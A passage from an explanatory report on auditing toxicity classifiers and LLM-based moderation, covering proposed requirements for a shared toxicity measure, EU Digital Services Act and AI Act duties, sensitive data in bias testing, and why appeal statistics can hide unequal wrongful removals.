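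| **A random sample of real posts as well, flagged and unflagged** | Error rates in use, including missed abuse | Why the model makes the errors |
| **Training data, annotators' instructions and annotator records as well** | Which causes are plausible | How much each cause contributes, unless someone retrains the model |

The last row matters because the right fix depends on the cause. If a classifier over-flags a dialect because its annotators misread it, the developer needs annotators fluent in that dialect. If the instructions told annotators to mark all profanity, the developer needs new instructions, and if the training texts came from a search for slurs, the developer needs a new sample. Perspective's users never had the records to determine which of these causes applied.

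A team that uses an LLM annotator rarely has the model's training data, but it can still give an auditor the prompt, the raw answers, the reference labels and an anonymous code for each annotator. In a white paper on AI moderation, Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits and that audits need independence, access, publicity and resources. Access alone isn't enough, because an auditor who sees everything but needs the operator's permission to publish can't tell users much.

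### Ten requirements for a shared measure

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's failures to draw up ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would own. The first five in the table are technical and the rest concern governance.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| **Reproducibility** | Recording the model, dataset and metric behind each result, and keeping a fixed version that others can cite |
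| **Validity** | Stating what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
| **Contextuality** | Accepting the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and reporting when they are missing |
| **Uncertainty** | Making the score reflect how far people agree, instead of the model's confidence |
| **Multilinguality** | Testing and reporting each language separately |
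| **Independence** | Keeping the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| **Transparency** | Opening the model weights, training data and annotation scheme to outside audit |
| **Legitimacy** | Defining toxicity with the affected communities and preserving their disagreements |
| **Accountability** | Having independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publishing their findings and the repairs |
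| **Sustainability** | Spreading the funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

No available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, covers seven languages compared with Perspective's 18, and scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the model behind its alias can change. Guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and people keep track of prompt versions no more carefully than they did model versions.

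Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues say guard models have made some progress in handling context. That seems generous, since whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on who is speaking, and a written policy doesn't give the model that information.

A team can meet the reproducibility requirement now by storing an open-weight model and publishing its prompt and settings. Validity takes much more work because it requires reference labels for each use. Transparency has a drawback, because public test texts can end up in training data. A shared measure would therefore probably need some texts that only auditors can see.

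The governance arrangements already exist elsewhere. For example, Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and passed it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Nobody has yet built a toxicity measure that meets the ten proposed requirements, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues didn't estimate the cost.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online services that carry or host other people's content, so it covers a labelling pipeline when such a service uses the labels for moderation. It places no duties on a researcher who counts toxic posts or a developer who filters training text.

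Services must describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review, in their terms and conditions, according to a European Parliament summary. Article 15 also requires them to publish regular reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, although small companies are exempt.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the Act leaves "accuracy" vague and doesn't specify which texts to test or whose labels count as correct. A platform using the labeller from the earlier worked example could truthfully report 95.75% accuracy without disclosing the sixfold gap in false positive rates. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down their figures by official EU language, but not by dialect or by the group a post mentions.

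Platforms above the small-company threshold must also handle complaints. Under Article 20 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), qualified staff must supervise decisions on them, and the platform can't rely solely on automated means. The rule doesn't require a person to judge each post afresh, so an employee who approves an LLM's recommendation might satisfy it. The experiments on human review suggest that such an employee would often accept the model's mistakes.

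The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including effects on freedom of expression and non-discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems influence those risks, and take account of regional and linguistic differences. They must also assess the risks before introducing anything likely to have a critical impact on them, which could well include replacing human reviewers with an LLM.

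These platforms have to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Article 37 adds yearly independent audits, and Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data, which is the most promising way to get a random sample of real posts. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure the gap in error rates between groups, and it sets no limit on that gap.

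### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, with stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. The list of these uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* doesn't include content moderation, but the same labeller could be high-risk when used for other purposes. The list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so it could cover an employer's use of the labeller to score staff messages for toxicity. It could also cover police use of the scores to profile people during an investigation.

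Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against them. It also covers how they label that data. If a company trains a workplace monitoring system on an LLM annotator's labels, it has to check those labels too, even if the annotator itself isn't high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

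The Act also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Being based outside the EU does not necessarily exempt a company, because the Act applies if people use its system's output in the EU.

| Use of the labels | Main duties under the Digital Services Act | High-risk rules of the AI Act |
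|---|---|---|
| **Academic study** | None | No |
| **Filtering a chatbot's training text** | None | Usually not |
| **Moderating a small forum** | Describe the moderation tools and give reasons for removals | No |
| **Moderating a larger platform** | Also report error indicators and handle complaints | No |
| **Moderating a platform with 45 million EU users** | Also assess risks, pay for audits and give researchers data | No |
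| **Monitoring employees' messages** | None | Yes, from December 2, 2027 |

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document how they selected and filtered their training data and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. Regulators can request that documentation, but outside researchers have no general right to see it. Data protection and discrimination law apply to every case in the table.

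### Sensitive data in bias tests

Some bias tests need information that the law protects. A team can't compare Black and white annotators' labels without recording race, and EU law treats data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements make this problem worse. A tool that takes context into account needs data on who is speaking and who is the target, and publishing the annotation scheme means publishing facts about the annotators. These records often describe the people whom a leak would hurt most.

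The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Since July 27, 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this exception to providers and deployers (professional users) of other AI systems and models, so it can cover a toxicity pipeline. The article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that in January the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary and closely limited. The final text requires strict necessity.

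A team that relies on Article 4a has to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. Matched pairs of invented sentences contain no personal data, so the team should try them first. For reclaimed slurs, it can ask annotators to suppose that the author belongs to the group, as Chance and colleagues did, instead of finding out who the author is. But a team can't learn from invented data how gay annotators judge a post. To study that, it can also ask annotators for explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis. It can't realistically get consent from everyone who wrote the posts when there are thousands of them.

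Outside audits are also difficult because the team isn't allowed to share its annotators' records with other parties, including auditors. It could run the auditor's code itself and return only totals, but totals for small groups can still reveal individuals' answers. If all five gay annotators called a post harmless, anyone who knows that a colleague was one of them knows that colleague's answer.

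The team must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, an auditor can't recheck the original comparison. Keeping a detailed description of the test, along with totals for large enough groups, would preserve some of the evidence.

When Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues archived Perspective's scores, they released them with record identifiers but without the texts. This protects people who later delete their posts, but it also means that some scores will no longer have a matching text.

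### Wrongful removals and missed hate

Civil society groups agree that platforms should test LLM moderation, but they worry about different errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, is most concerned about wrongful removals. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out its eight recommendations in July. Companies should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
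- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones
- let users appeal and explain the context, with human moderators deciding
- assess the effects on human rights and publish the results
- audit outside vendors against the same principles

The other two recommendations are that governments should not require automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. The demand that humans decide appeals goes further than the Digital Services Act.

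As evidence, York and McSherry cite leaked documents indicating that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". York and McSherry don't explain what the 77% is a percentage of. If 77% of the deletions were wrong, the share of harmless Arabic posts that Meta deleted could still be small. The documents also indicated that Meta's systems often missed hate speech.

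CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, puts more weight on those misses. Its October comment to the Oversight Board describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption reads "6 million" next to a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A pipeline that received only the caption would have almost no evidence that the post was antisemitic. CyberWell also warns about jokes and disclaimers that disguise hate, and about abuse in usernames and audio. These examples illustrate how moderation can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

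The two groups would move the threshold in opposite directions, but both complaints can be true of the same system. A labeller that relies on familiar words may remove a harmless post that uses a slur and pass an attack that uses an emoji. An audit that reported only one error rate would address only one group's complaint.

The Oversight Board had invited such comments on October 1, 2026, when it opened its inquiry into LLM moderation. It sees possible benefits in fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. Its concerns include built-in bias, invented answers, poor handling of sarcasm and coded language, and reliability in a crisis. It asked for advice on testing and auditing these systems, on sending cases to human reviewers and on appeals.

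The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which few outside researchers have. This access could reveal problems that queries can't, but other people won't be able to check the underlying data. Meta also funds the Board, through a trust. The resulting report will offer non-binding guidance to the whole industry.

### What appeals reveal about bias

Appeals can warn of over-flagging and help locate its cause. If many successful appeals involve the same reclaimed slur, the team knows which rule to examine. Staff can also sort appeals by the group each post mentions, which doesn't require asking users about their own identity. But appeals are a poor way to compare groups, because people whose posts are removed aren't all equally likely to appeal.

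In the hypothetical example below, a platform removes 1,000 posts about each of two groups, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Authors appeal 30% of the wrongful removals of posts about group A and 10% of all other removals.

| | Posts about group A | Posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful removals** | 200 | 400 |
| **Appeals against wrongful removals** | 60 | 40 |
| **Appeals against correct removals** | 80 | 60 |
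| **Share of appeals upheld** | 43% | 40% |

The platform wrongly removes twice as many posts about group B as about group A, but its treatment of the two groups looks similar when judged by appeals, and group A has more successful ones. This mismatch could arise if people who wrote about group B had lost earlier appeals or couldn't use the form in their own language. York and McSherry report that, according to researchers in Arabic-speaking countries, ways to challenge a removal there have nearly collapsed. A low number of successful appeals from those countries would be weak evidence that moderation there is good.

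Human reviewers also make mistakes, and those who misread a dialect in the same way as the model will reject valid appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body for a second opinion. Few users do this, and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

Complaints can reveal some missed abuse too, because Article 20 also covers people whose reports a platform has rejected. They don't reveal abuse that nobody reports, such as insults in a group whose members all approve of them. Outside moderation, there is usually nothing to appeal. People will probably never find out that a researcher counted their comment as toxic or that a developer dropped it from a training set.

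A platform can correct for uneven appeals by having people review a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. In the example, reviewing 200 removed posts per group would give an estimated share of wrongful removals of about 20% for group A and 40% for group B, with margins of error of 6 and 7 percentage points. To turn these shares into false positive rates, an auditor would also need to know how many harmless posts about each group the platform left up.
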